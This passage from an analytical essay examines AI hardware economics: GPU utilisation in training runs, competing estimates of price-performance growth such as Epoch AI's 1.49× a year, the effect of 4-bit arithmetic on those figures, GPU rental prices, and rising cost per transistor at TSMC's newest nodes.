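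Epoch AI's estimate of the trend, the basis for Nesov's anchor, has also changed. In 2022, Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.5 years across 470 GPUs and every 2.07 years for those common in machine-learning research, which is growth of 1.32 and 1.40 times a year. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, gave 1.3, and the latest estimate is 1.49. Both the data and the methods changed. The 1.3 estimate divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, while the 1.49 estimate uses chip prices alone and gives more weight to chips that sold well. Over a decade, growth of 1.49 times a year produces almost four times as much improvement as 1.3, so forecasters who extend the trend still have to choose which estimate to use.

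## The view that large hardware gains remain

Dan Fu answered Dettmers's December 2025 essay within a week. Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego and leads the kernels team at Together AI, a cloud company. Kernels are the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a GPU. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises Fu's essay, he accepts that the physical constraints are real but thinks current systems are far from reaching them. He says that large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and that today's models reflect chips that are already old. Other optimists expect AI to speed up chip design, and one group of researchers has set a target of a 1,000-fold efficiency gain by about 2035.

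### How much of a chip's speed training uses

Developers calculate utilisation from how fast a model gets through its training text:

**utilisation = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak FLOP/s**

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that training a model takes 6*P* + 12*Lds* operations per token, where *P* is the number of weights. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and calculating how to adjust each weight takes about four more operations. The second term covers attention, which relates each token to the others in the text, and depends on the number of layers *L*, their width *d* and the text's length *s*.

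Utilisation tends to fall as models grow, because developers have to split a larger model across more chips, which then wait for each other's results. According to the same guide, scattering a job at random across 512 GPUs can make it two to three times slower.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives unusually detailed figures on how much of its chips' capacity a training run used. Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300s, the successor to the GB200. The chips reached 21% of their 16-bit peak when running smoothly, but slow restarts after failures lowered the average to 18%. The run needed 103 recoveries in 21.9 days, and only 77% of that time went into training steps that Reflection kept. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14% of the chips' peak over the whole period, although some of the loss came from 1.7 days of other work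 on the cluster. Estimating from the token count gives a similar 13%, since training 23.4 billion active weights on 23.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Reflection reports just 7.7% for a later stage with texts of up to 512,000 tokens. That figure is probably too low, because Reflection counts only the 6*P* term, and attention accounts for a much larger share of the arithmetic when texts are long.

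Other companies also have trouble keeping their GPUs fully used. The Information reported in *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* that xAI, which has around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, had a utilization rate of about 11%. A researcher at a rival called that appallingly low, but said that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to pass 40%.

Fu's 20% also depends on which peak speed he measures against, and some of the apparent waste comes from using a faster peak. One of his examples is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained largely with 8-bit arithmetic. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that in tests of Nvidia's training software, an H100 training this model in 8-bit arithmetic performed 368 trillion operations a second. That is 19% of the chip's 8-bit peak but 37% of its 16-bit peak, close to the 41% that Meta reached with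 Llama 3.

Utilisation is also low partly because developers have sensibly chosen mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Beam, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. Beam uses less than 5% of its weights for any one token. This reduces arithmetic much more than data movement, so utilisation falls even though the model becomes cheaper to train. A developer could raise utilisation by going back to a model that uses every weight, but would probably get a worse model for the same money.

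### What better utilisation is worth

Raising utilization from 20% to 40% would double the useful computing from the same chips. Hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 a year takes about two years to provide the same gain.

| Change in utilisation | Gain in useful computing | Years of hardware progress at 1.4× a year | Extra growth per year if spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 2× | 2.1 | 1.07× |
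| 20% to 60% | 3× | 3.3 | 1.12× |
| 11% to 40% | 3.6× | 3.8 | 1.14× |
| 20% to 100% | 5× | 4.8 | 1.17× |

No one will reach 100% utilisation, and even that would fall short of the "next order of magnitude" that Together AI says is available from designing software and hardware together. The rest of the gain would have to come from other changes, such as 4-bit training, which Fu also recommends. The estimate of 10¹⁸ operations per dollar for an H100 already assumes 40% utilisation, so doubling utilisation from 20% would only bring the chip up to that estimate.

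Running models seems to offer more room for improvement, since Together AI puts utilisation there below 10%. However, low utilisation is normal for this work because memory is usually the limit. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* calls the share of memory bandwidth in use a fairer measure in many cases.

Low utilisation can be rational while companies are racing. In *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, Trask imagines a lab that can train a model in three months for $100 million or in eight months for $10 million. He argues that it will pay the extra $90 million because being first attracts talent, investors and customers. If budgets stopped growing, companies would have more reason to use their chips efficiently, so part of the gain from higher utilisation may arrive as spending levels off.

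Electricity savings would be smaller than hardware savings because a GPU that does more arithmetic generally draws more power, though the relationship isn't simple. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) looks for a linear relationship only where arithmetic limits the training, since a GPU waiting for memory can stay busy while its utilisation falls.

### New chips take time to show results

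A developer has to install a new generation of chips, get the software working, and train and release a model before anyone sees what the chips can do. Fu therefore calls models a lagging indicator. When he wrote, clusters with more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had barely begun to affect the models people could use.

The GB200's record supports his view. In August 2025 its software was still too immature for large training runs, but by March 2026 *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reported a GB200 training DeepSeek-V3 at 1,048 trillion operations a second, 2.8 times the speed of an H100. A GB200 has to run 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to match its training per dollar, so it delivered about 1.8 times as much. The comparison slightly favours the GB200, because some of the newer systems had fewer chips, which makes high utilisation easier.

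Memory can also limit the size of models. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* suggested that models with tens of trillions of weights, about ten times as many as existing ones, might become practical around the end of 2026. Nesov expected Google's Ironwood TPUs to allow this, because even the smallest group, with 256 chips, has 50 terabytes of memory.

Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, doubts that bigger clusters will bring much better models. He writes that Microsoft and OpenAI built a massive supercomputer to train a successor to GPT-4, and that the resulting model "wasn't very good". OpenAI withdrew it in July 2025. This is only one case, and it predates the first large run completed on GB200 racks. It is also mainly evidence about what computing can achieve, not what it costs.

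Fu's point is a good answer to the claim that recent models show hardware has stalled. But it adds nothing to the forecast for the 2030s, because estimates of price-performance include a chip once companies can buy it, and Epoch AI's trend already includes the GB200.

### AI-designed chips and software

AI could improve hardware by writing better kernels, which would raise utilisation, and by finding circuits and layouts that do the same arithmetic with less area or power. It could also shorten the time needed to design a chip, the only one of these effects that would directly make new generations arrive more often.

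Most of the evidence so far concerns software. In his debate with Dettmers, Fu said that AI agents had crossed a threshold even for writing GPU kernels, described in the PodRocket show notes as "final boss" work. Together AI says the agents do this work with human guidance. In a Hot Chips tutorial, *DSL for GPU Kernels & Automatic Kernel Authoring with LLMs*, Dao (2025) said that programming languages with good abstractions make kernels easier for language models to write.

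*ForgeTrain* (2026) goes further and has AI build complete training programs for the H100 and for Huawei's Ascend chips. But its models have at most about a billion weights, so training them avoids most of the communication problems of a frontier run. On Ascend, it is also unclear whether the baseline software counts operations the same way. *Why are CUDA kernels hard to optimize?* raises a more general problem. Most AI-written kernels are tuned for one or a few problem sizes, and no tool yet seems to produce fast, correct code for every size.

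*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets a goal of using AI to make chip design cycles at least three times faster within ten years. The effect on price-performance depends on how much of the time between chip generations is spent on design. Suppose a generation takes two years and doubles price-performance. If design takes half of that time, designing three times faster would shorten the cycle to 16 months and raise annual growth in price-performance from 1.4 times to 1.7 times. If design takes only a quarter, growth would rise to 1.5 times.

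Both results assume that each generation still doubles price-performance. If manufacturing progress limits the gains, chips designed more quickly will each improve less. If design ideas limit them, AI would also have to supply those ideas faster.

### Efficiency targets for 2035

Chen and colleagues wrote their roadmap after a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. Most of them work at universities, but others work at Nvidia, Google, AMD, IBM, OpenAI and the memory maker SK Hynix. Their targets measure quite different things:

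| Target for about 2035 | What it measures | Growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000× "intelligence per joule" | Useful results on tasks, per unit of energy | 2.0× |
| More than 100× end-to-end energy efficiency | Whole systems | 1.6× |
| At least 60% sustained utilisation | How fully clusters are used | 1.12×, starting from 20% |
| At least 3× faster chip design | Time to design a chip | – |

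The 1,000-fold gain combines 10-fold from better models and algorithms, 20-fold from better and more fully used silicon, and fivefold from better systems, so it is not a target for the energy of a single arithmetic operation. In Dao's tutorial, intelligence per dollar equals intelligence per operation multiplied by operations per dollar, and the same holds for joules. The 10-fold gain from models and algorithms raises intelligence per operation, because it reduces the number of operations a task needs without reducing the cost or energy of each one.

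That leaves a 100-fold gain to come from hardware and systems, including better utilisation. Chen and colleagues put utilisation in real deployments at 5–20%. If "utilisation" here means the share of peak speed, going from 20% to 60% gives a threefold gain, and the hardware itself has to improve 33-fold. Over ten years, that means improving 1.42 times a year, almost exactly Nesov's rate. Starting from 10% utilisation, the hardware would need to improve only 1.3 times a year. So the most ambitious-sounding target here is compatible with the ordinary trend, as long as performance per watt keeps pace with performance per dollar.

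Chen and colleagues' schedule is harder to believe. They have high confidence in a 100-fold gain within five years and moderate confidence in a 1,000-fold gain within six to ten. If hardware improves 1.4 times a year, it will improve about fivefold in five years, so models, utilisation and systems would have to supply almost 20-fold. Chen and colleagues propose methods such as stacking memory directly on processors, optical links and analog computing, but they don't derive the size of each gain.

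### Whether the gains can be repeated

A company can raise utilisation from 20% to 40% only once. The same goes for replacing a wasteful circuit or removing a kernel bottleneck. Dettmers makes this objection about GPU features, and it applies at least as well to software.

Optimists reply that there are many such gains and that they multiply. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that optimising the model, the kernels and the chip together combines several twofold gains into a 100-fold gain. That takes almost seven independent doublings, some of which would reduce the number of operations instead of making each one cheaper. Optimising a model and chip together can also make the model work less well on other chips. Patel says that DeepSeek designed its model's experts for the H100's generation, and that the model runs poorly on Google's TPUs.

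New chips and new models also create new inefficiencies to remove. SemiAnalysis recorded a 110-fold increase in the speed of one DeepSeek model on an AMD chip in 26 days, with no change to the hardware. This was possible only because the first version was extremely slow. Chen and colleagues note that new chips often arrive before the software for the previous generation is fully tuned.

But closing the gap doesn't produce lasting growth if it reopens with each new generation of chips. If utilisation drops to 20% each time and climbs back to 40% before the next generation, its average stays the same, and useful computing per dollar grows only as fast as peak speed per dollar. The published figures show no upward trend. Cotra put utilisation at about half in 2022, Llama 3 reached 41%, and Beam reached 21% on much newer chips.

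AI agents that tuned software within days would raise average utilisation, but only up to a ceiling. If utilisation tripled over ten years while peak price-performance grew 1.4 times a year, useful computing per dollar would rise 87-fold instead of 29-fold, and growth would then return to 1.4 times a year. Faster growth would last only if AI kept finding new ways to improve the chips themselves, and did so faster than human designers have. Fu's argument about unused capacity neither supports nor rules out that possibility.

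## What past measurements show about price-performance

Dettmers places the peak of GPU performance per cost around 2018. Measurements of whether a dollar has bought more computing since then can be inflated by mixing number formats. According to "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, performance rose 1,000-fold from 2016 to 2024. As Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, this compares the P100's 19 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers with the B200's 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. The second figure also assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles peak speed when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Narrower numbers account for a factor of four and sparsity for a factor of two. The remaining gain is about 130-fold, and it is in speed per chip rather than per dollar, because the comparison leaves out price.

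### How Epoch AI measures price-performance

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate avoids most of this problem by counting bit-operations per second, which usually come out the same in every format. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI calculated

**performance per dollar = combined bit-operations per second of all chips sold ÷ combined price of those chips**

in constant 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. This method weights each chip by the money spent on it, so a very cost-effective chip that sold in small numbers barely moves the average. Google's TPU v6e, despite its very high score, took under 3% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 took 79%.

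Average price-performance rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² in late 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the 12 quarters gives Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year.

Epoch AI gives every chip except the H100 a single price for the whole time it is sold, so the measure would not reflect any later discounts on the GB200.

### Why a three-year fit is fragile

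Over those three years, price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. By the last quarter of 2025 that move was nearly complete, and average price-performance rose less than 3% from the previous quarter. The 49% figure therefore mostly reflects one change of chip generation, averaged over a period that happened to include it.

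Other ways of summarising the same data give different rates. Growth from the first quarter to the last is only 40% a year, but the first quarter was unusual because nearly a third of spending went to a mixed group of chips that were more cost-effective than the H100. Starting one quarter later raises the figure to 48%. Comparing the 2023 average with the 2025 average gives 53%.

The 90% interval, 36% to 66%, doesn't cover this uncertainty very well. Epoch AI got it by resampling the same 12 quarters, which can't show what a second change of generation would have looked like.

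### The GB300's lead is only in 4-bit arithmetic

Bit-operations also fail to remove the effect of number formats in one important case. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300, the version of the GB300 sold in ordinary servers, runs 3.1 times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, instead of the usual two times. The GB200 follows the usual pattern:

| Peak speed | GB200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
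| 8-bit, trillion operations per second | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| 4-bit, trillion operations per second | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| 8-bit, trillion bit-operations per second | 40,000 | 36,000 |
| 4-bit, trillion bit-operations per second | 40,000 | 56,000 |

The GB300's lead over the GB200 in performance per dollar depends entirely on 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's figures put that lead at 32%, which matches the GB300's 4-bit speed. At 8-bit precision, the GB300 would offer about 15% less performance per dollar than the GB200, because it costs more and is no faster. The GB300 in a full rack may run slightly faster than the B300, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

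Buyers do get more memory for the B300's higher price. It has 270 gigabytes, compared with 192 for the B200, and the measure of bit-operations per dollar does not account for memory.

More than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025 went to the GB300, so this one chip has a large effect on the trend:

| Method, using Epoch AI's quarterly data | GB300 at its 4-bit speed | GB300 at its 8-bit speed |
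|---|---|---|
| Exponential fit to 12 quarters | 49% a year | 40% a year |
| First quarter to last quarter | 40% a year | 30% a year |
| 2023 average to 2025 average | 53% a year | 43% a year |

The left column applies to developers who can do useful work in 4-bit arithmetic, while the right column is closer to what a dollar bought for anyone training in 8 or 16 bits.

### Earlier estimates

Older studies mostly found slower growth. Grace estimated in 2017 that computing was taking about 12 years to become ten times cheaper, when it had previously taken four. Her data came from theoretical GPU speeds and a collection of benchmark results, both of which she described as messy. The 2.1-year doubling time that Nesov used comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, a 2023 study of 47 accelerators.

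| Estimate | Chips and period | What it counts | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | GPUs and benchmark records, to 2017 | Theoretical speed and benchmark scores | 1.2× |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed | 1.32× |
| The same study | Fastest GPUs only | 32-bit speed | 1.26× |
| The same study | GPUs common in machine learning | 32-bit speed | 1.40× |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 47 accelerators | 32-bit speed | 1.39× |
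| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit speed | 1.31× |
| The same study | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed | 1.41× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Bit-operations | 1.49× |

Much of the spread comes from which speeds each study counts. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts ordinary 32-bit speed, which leaves out most of what AI developers use. It notes that modern training usually runs at lower precision and so may be faster than its figures suggest. Del Sozzo and colleagues instead use Tensor Core speed for any chip whose Tensor Cores support the format, which is partly why their 16-bit rate is ten percentage points above their 32-bit rate. Over 18 years, that gap compounds to a difference of about 3.5-fold.

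Rahman of Epoch AI, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed per chip grew 36% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62%. Epoch AI analysed Tensor Core speeds separately from ordinary speeds. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined them because the two kinds of circuit compete for space on the same chip. Combining them better measures what a buyer gained, but it mixes the one-time jump from the introduction of Tensor Cores into the yearly rate.

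The growth rate also depends on which chips are included. For the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year, 16-bit speed grew 69% a year and price 23%, so speed per dollar grew about 37%. That is slightly slower than for the full range, because the best chip of the year sells at a premium. Epoch AI's 2022 study also found slower growth for the fastest GPUs. The prices are uncertain too, because Nvidia doesn't usually publish them for data-centre chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped about a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar analysis for lack of a price.

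Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. It raises Epoch AI's figure from 45% to 49%, so it would raise the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found in unadjusted dollars by a few points.

### What has happened since 2018

Epoch AI compares the GB300 with the P100 of 2016. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Cost-effectiveness therefore improved by a factor of 1.49 a year over nine years. If the GB300 is measured at its 8-bit speed, the gain is about 24-fold, or a factor of 1.42 a year.

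This looks like a decisive answer to Dettmers, but the P100 is a convenient starting point. It was Nvidia's last data-centre GPU before Tensor Cores arrived in 2017, so the comparison includes a very large gain from before his cut-off. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough split by generation, after adjusting the A100's price for inflation since its release in 2020:

| Step | Period | Gain in bit-operations per dollar | Growth per year |
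|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to A100 | 2016 to 2020 | 8.6× | 1.7× |
| A100 to H100 | 2020 to early 2023 | 1.5× | 1.15× |
| H100 to GB200 | early 2023 to late 2024 | 2.1× | 1.55× |
| A100 to GB200 | 2020 to late 2024 | 3.2× | 1.3× |

Tensor Cores probably account for most of the first step. Epoch AI's 2023 study estimates, from limited data, that Tensor Cores working on 16-bit numbers are about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Halving the bits explains about a factor of two, which leaves a factor of about five for the Tensor Cores.

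Price-performance more than tripled from the A100 to the GB200, well after Dettmers's 2018 peak. Narrower formats contributed none of that gain, since all three chips in that stretch score the same in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Dettmers is right that no later gain has matched the one around 2018. Since 2020, price-performance has grown about 1.3 times a year, below the 1.4 that Nesov extrapolates and well below Epoch AI's 1.49.

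The slow step from the A100 to the H100 also helps explain why Epoch AI's recent figure is so high. The H100 was about three times as fast as the A100, but it offered only 1.5 times the performance per dollar at its 2023 price of $30,000, when buyers were competing for scarce chips. A trend that starts from those prices and ends with Blackwell reflects both recovery from a shortage and technical progress.

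### Prices of the newest chips

Nvidia's Vera Rubin had only just reached customers by autumn 2026. ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026) reported in late September that the server maker Supermicro had begun shipping Vera Rubin racks. Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025, before those shipments, so analysts' price estimates are the best available guide.

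Those estimates vary a lot. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026) gives analysts' figures of about $4 million for a GB300 rack, $6–9 million for a Rubin rack and $21 million for its successor, Rubin Ultra. The top of the Rubin range is close to Bernstein's $9.1 million.

Bernstein also compared speeds, which were reported as 2,520 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for a Rubin rack and 720 × 10¹⁵ for a Blackwell rack, both in 8-bit arithmetic. The 8-bit label is doubtful, because the Blackwell figure works out to 10 × 10¹⁵ for each of the rack's 72 GPUs, which is the GB200's 4-bit peak and twice its 8-bit peak. The Rubin figure is probably a 4-bit speed as well. If so, a Rubin rack is 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 rack in 4-bit arithmetic.

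The GB200 rack cost $3.9 million by Patel and Nishball's count, so the gain per dollar depends on which Rubin price is right:

| Price of a Rubin rack | Speed per dollar relative to a GB200 rack | Growth per year over about two years |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 2.3× | 1.5× |
| $7.9 million (Bernstein, with older memory prices) | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| $9.1 million (Bernstein) | 1.5× | 1.2× |

Rubin would keep up with Epoch AI's trend only at the lowest price. It would do better than Bernstein's main estimate if memory prices rose less than Bernstein expects.

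Nvidia's own figures show much larger gains. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reported token costs 35 times lower on Rubin than on the GB300. Nvidia measured this on coding agents, which repeatedly feed long histories back into the model. The result, like the GB200's twelvefold gain on DeepSeek R1, applies to one kind of work, not to the cost of arithmetic in general.

### Rental prices

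Many developers rent their chips by the hour, and rents respond to the market much faster than list prices do. Rents fell for most of the period since 2023, then rose sharply in 2026.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks the price of one-year H100 contracts through a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. The typical price dropped to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then climbed to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributed the rise to demand from AI agents and image and video generation, and to memory prices that made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed buying them. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

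| Period | H100 composite index, per hour | H100 contract range, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

These figures come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite index combines market prices from many cloud companies, with most weight on the largest, and the contract range comes from the survey. According to the index, a dollar of rent bought 1.4 times as much H100 computing each year from late 2023 to March 2026. The middle of the contract range gives only 1.1 times a year for the same chip and period. The contract figure is probably closer to what most buyers paid, because long contracts make up most rentals by value and companies don't necessarily pay posted prices.

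By March 2026, contract rents were back to their spring 2024 level. A developer who signed a one-year H100 contract that month got 28% less computing per dollar than one who signed the previous October. The cost of owning an H100 kept falling, so the extra rent went to the chips' owners.

Comparing two chips at the same moment is more informative about the hardware. In April 2026, the composite index was $3.68 an hour for the B200 and $2.82 for the H100. Since a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast, renting one bought about 1.9 times as much peak computing per dollar, in line with Epoch AI's comparison of purchase prices.

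By October, the length of a contract mattered more than the generation of the chip. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, collected what cloud companies earn per megawatt of data centre. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s, which gives a rough hourly price for each:

| Length of commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year | Approximate price per GB300-hour |
|---|---|---|
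| 3–6 months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million | $9.50 |
| 3 years (IREN) | over $20 million | over $4.80 |
| 5 years (several contracts) | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.40 |

The companies signed these contracts at different times, and not all the contracts are for GB300s, so the last column is only a rough guide. Building the data centre costs about $9–11 million per megawatt per year when spread over five years. A short contract at $40 million brings in about four times that because chips are scarce, and the price has little connection to the cost of the hardware.

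The shortage may already be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in recent weeks, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that GPU rents and token prices moved in opposite directions during the year, so neither reliably indicates the other.

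None of this confirms a steady gain of 49% a year. Rents rose in early 2026 while the hardware was improving, and if the oversupply lasts, they could fall much faster than the hardware improves. Purchase prices are a better measure, and on most estimates for Rubin, they imply that price-performance has grown by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 a year since the GB200.

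## Rising cost per transistor at leading-edge nodes

For decades, much of the improvement in computing came from manufacturing, because each new process node made transistors cheaper. Holt (2016), in *Moore's Law*, compared the first commercial microprocessor with an Intel chip made about 44 years later. The price per transistor had fallen 60,000-fold, so a dollar bought about 28% more transistors each year on average. At the newest nodes, the price per transistor is probably rising.

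### What a transistor costs

A chip designer pays for whole wafers and gets a certain number of working transistors from each:

**cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (usable area × transistor density × yield)**

Nvidia's B200 makes a good example. It has two dies of about 800 mm² each, and TSMC makes them on 4NP, a refined version of its N5 node. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60% of the dies work. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², but only about 64 whole dies of this size fit on it, which leaves 51,200 mm² of usable area. Each die has 104 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware, or 0.13 billion per square millimetre. So a billion working transistors cost

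$17,000 ÷ (51,200 × 0.13 × 0.6) ≈ $4.30

The cost depends heavily on yield. Epoch AI considers yields from 40% to 70% plausible, and the cost would be $6.40 at 40% and $3.60 at 70%.

### Why new nodes used to be cheaper

Wafers have always become more expensive from one node to the next, but density used to rise much faster. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* collects reported prices for TSMC wafers:

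| Node | Reported wafer price | Relative to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm (2004) | $2,000 | – |
| 28 nm (2014) | $3,000 | 1.5× |
| 10 nm (2016) | $6,000 | 2× |
| 7 nm (2018) | $10,000 | 1.7× |
| N5 (2020) | $16,000 | 1.6× |
| N3 | $18,000–20,000 | 1.1–1.25× |
| N2 | about $30,000 | 1.5–1.7× |
| A16 | up to $45,000 | up to 1.5× |

Going from 90 to 28 nm should fit about ten times as many transistors into the same area, if the node names reflect real dimensions. At 1.5 times the price, that would cut the cost per transistor by about 85%.

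Gordon Moore thought in the 1990s that Moore's law would fail if the cost of a given area of silicon rose by more than 30%, according to Dan Hutcheson in *Moore's Law broken?*. If density doubles and the cost of the area rises 30%, a transistor costs 0.65 times as much as before, close to the 0.7 that the industry traditionally expected from each node. But density no longer doubles. Fred Chen found in *Declining density scaling trend for TSMC nodes* that TSMC's density less than doubled from 7 nm to 5 nm, and increased by a smaller factor still at 3 nm.

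### Why wafers became so expensive

Smaller features take more manufacturing steps and better machines. The most demanding layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints patterns with very short-wavelength light. An EUV machine costs around $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Patel and Ahmad (2022) reported in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* that the first version of TSMC's N3 process used about 25 EUV layers, almost double the number in N5. That version was expensive and had poor yields, so TSMC developed a simpler one, N3E, with 19 EUV layers.

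Equipment makes up about 80% of a factory's initial cost. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost roughly $16 billion at N5 and costs $28–30 billion at N2 and A16. Spread over five years of full production, or three million wafers, that comes to about $5,300 per wafer at N5 and $9,700 at the newer nodes.

TSMC also has to buy more of its equipment new. Bajarin says TSMC could reuse 60–70% of it at the last major transition, but the share is now collapsing because two changes are making much of the old equipment obsolete. The first is gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC introduced at N2 and in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. The second is backside power delivery, which arrives with A16 and moves the power wiring to the underside of the chip. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor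 Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said the company was still converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm chips. This is consistent with Bajarin's account, because N5 and N3 both use the older type of transistor.

Finally, on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking. An SRAM cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres at both N5 and N3E. Patel and Ahmad estimate that a typical chip, with 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, is only 1.3 times as dense at N3E as at N5. The wafer cost about 35% more, so the cost per transistor rose by about 4%. In the best case for pure logic, density rose by 56% and the cost per transistor fell by 13%. Designers can avoid part of the problem by putting memory and analog circuits on separate dies made at an older, cheaper node, but they then have to pay to join the dies.

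### The step from N3 to N2

N2 fits about 15% more transistors into the same area than N3, so the cost per transistor rises if a wafer costs over 15% more. Whether it does is disputed. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) sets out two press reports that agree on the price of an N2 wafer, about $30,000, but not on the price of an N3 wafer:

| N3 wafer | N2 wafer | Change in wafer price | Change in cost per transistor |
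|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $30,000 | +50% | +30% |
| $25,000 | $30,000 | +20% | +4% |
| $27,000 | $30,000 | +11% | −3% |

The first row comes from EE Times and the other two from Investor.com's range. PhoneArena, however, applied the 10–20% rise to a $20,000 wafer and concluded that an N2 wafer would cost only $22,000–24,000.

We can check the N3 price against TSMC's revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data lists $25.6 billion of revenue from 3 nm wafers in 2025 and cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that TSMC shipped about 1.19 million of them. Dividing revenue by shipments gives an average of $21,600 per wafer. At that price, moving to N2 raises the cost per transistor by about 21%.

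This check is only as reliable as the wafer count, which SemiAnalysis may have based on an assumed price. The average also includes customers on older contracts, and N3 prices were due to rise by a few percent in 2026, which would narrow the gap. Still, a rise of 10–25% in cost per transistor looks more likely than either no change or the full 30%. All these figures are for equal yields, but a new node usually starts with lower ones, so the first N2 chips probably cost more per transistor than estimated here.

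### How long the cost has been flat

At a chip industry conference in 2023, Milind Shah of Google showed that the cost of 100 million transistors had not fallen since 28 nm, the node TSMC put into mass production around 2012. Zvi Or-Bach, who had argued the same in 2014, quotes Shah's conclusion that cost scaling "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Or-Bach runs MonolithIC 3D, which develops three-dimensional chips, so he would benefit commercially if ordinary shrinking ended. Shah, whose employer buys a lot of chips, has no such obvious interest.

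By other figures, the cost did fall after 28 nm, but slowly. Nvidia's GM200, a 28 nm graphics chip from 2015, has 8 billion transistors on about 600 mm². The B200 is roughly ten times as dense, while the reported price of a wafer rose less than sixfold between the two nodes. If yields were equal, the cost per transistor fell by about 40% in a decade, and by more after inflation. That is much slower than a fall to 0.7 times the previous cost at each node.

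TechPowerUp reported that a wafer cost $5,992 at 10 nm and $16,988 at 5 nm, and that transistor density rose by 229%, which would make transistors about 14% cheaper. But that calculation may use TSMC's advertised density. Patel and Ahmad say that logic at N5 was about 52% denser than at the previous node, rather than the 84% TSMC had announced. Correcting for this would turn the 14% fall into a rise of about 4%.

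Bajarin estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 at N5 and will cost about $11 at A16, with a plausible range from the high single digits to the low teens. In his model, the cost was roughly flat up to N3E and rises at N2 and A16. He had to piece together much of the data and says that the direction of change is more certain than the exact level.

The reported wafer prices give a similar direction but a smaller rise. From N5 to A16, the price goes from about $17,500, Epoch AI's median estimate for N5, to as much as $45,000, or 2.6 times. Density rises about 1.6 times:

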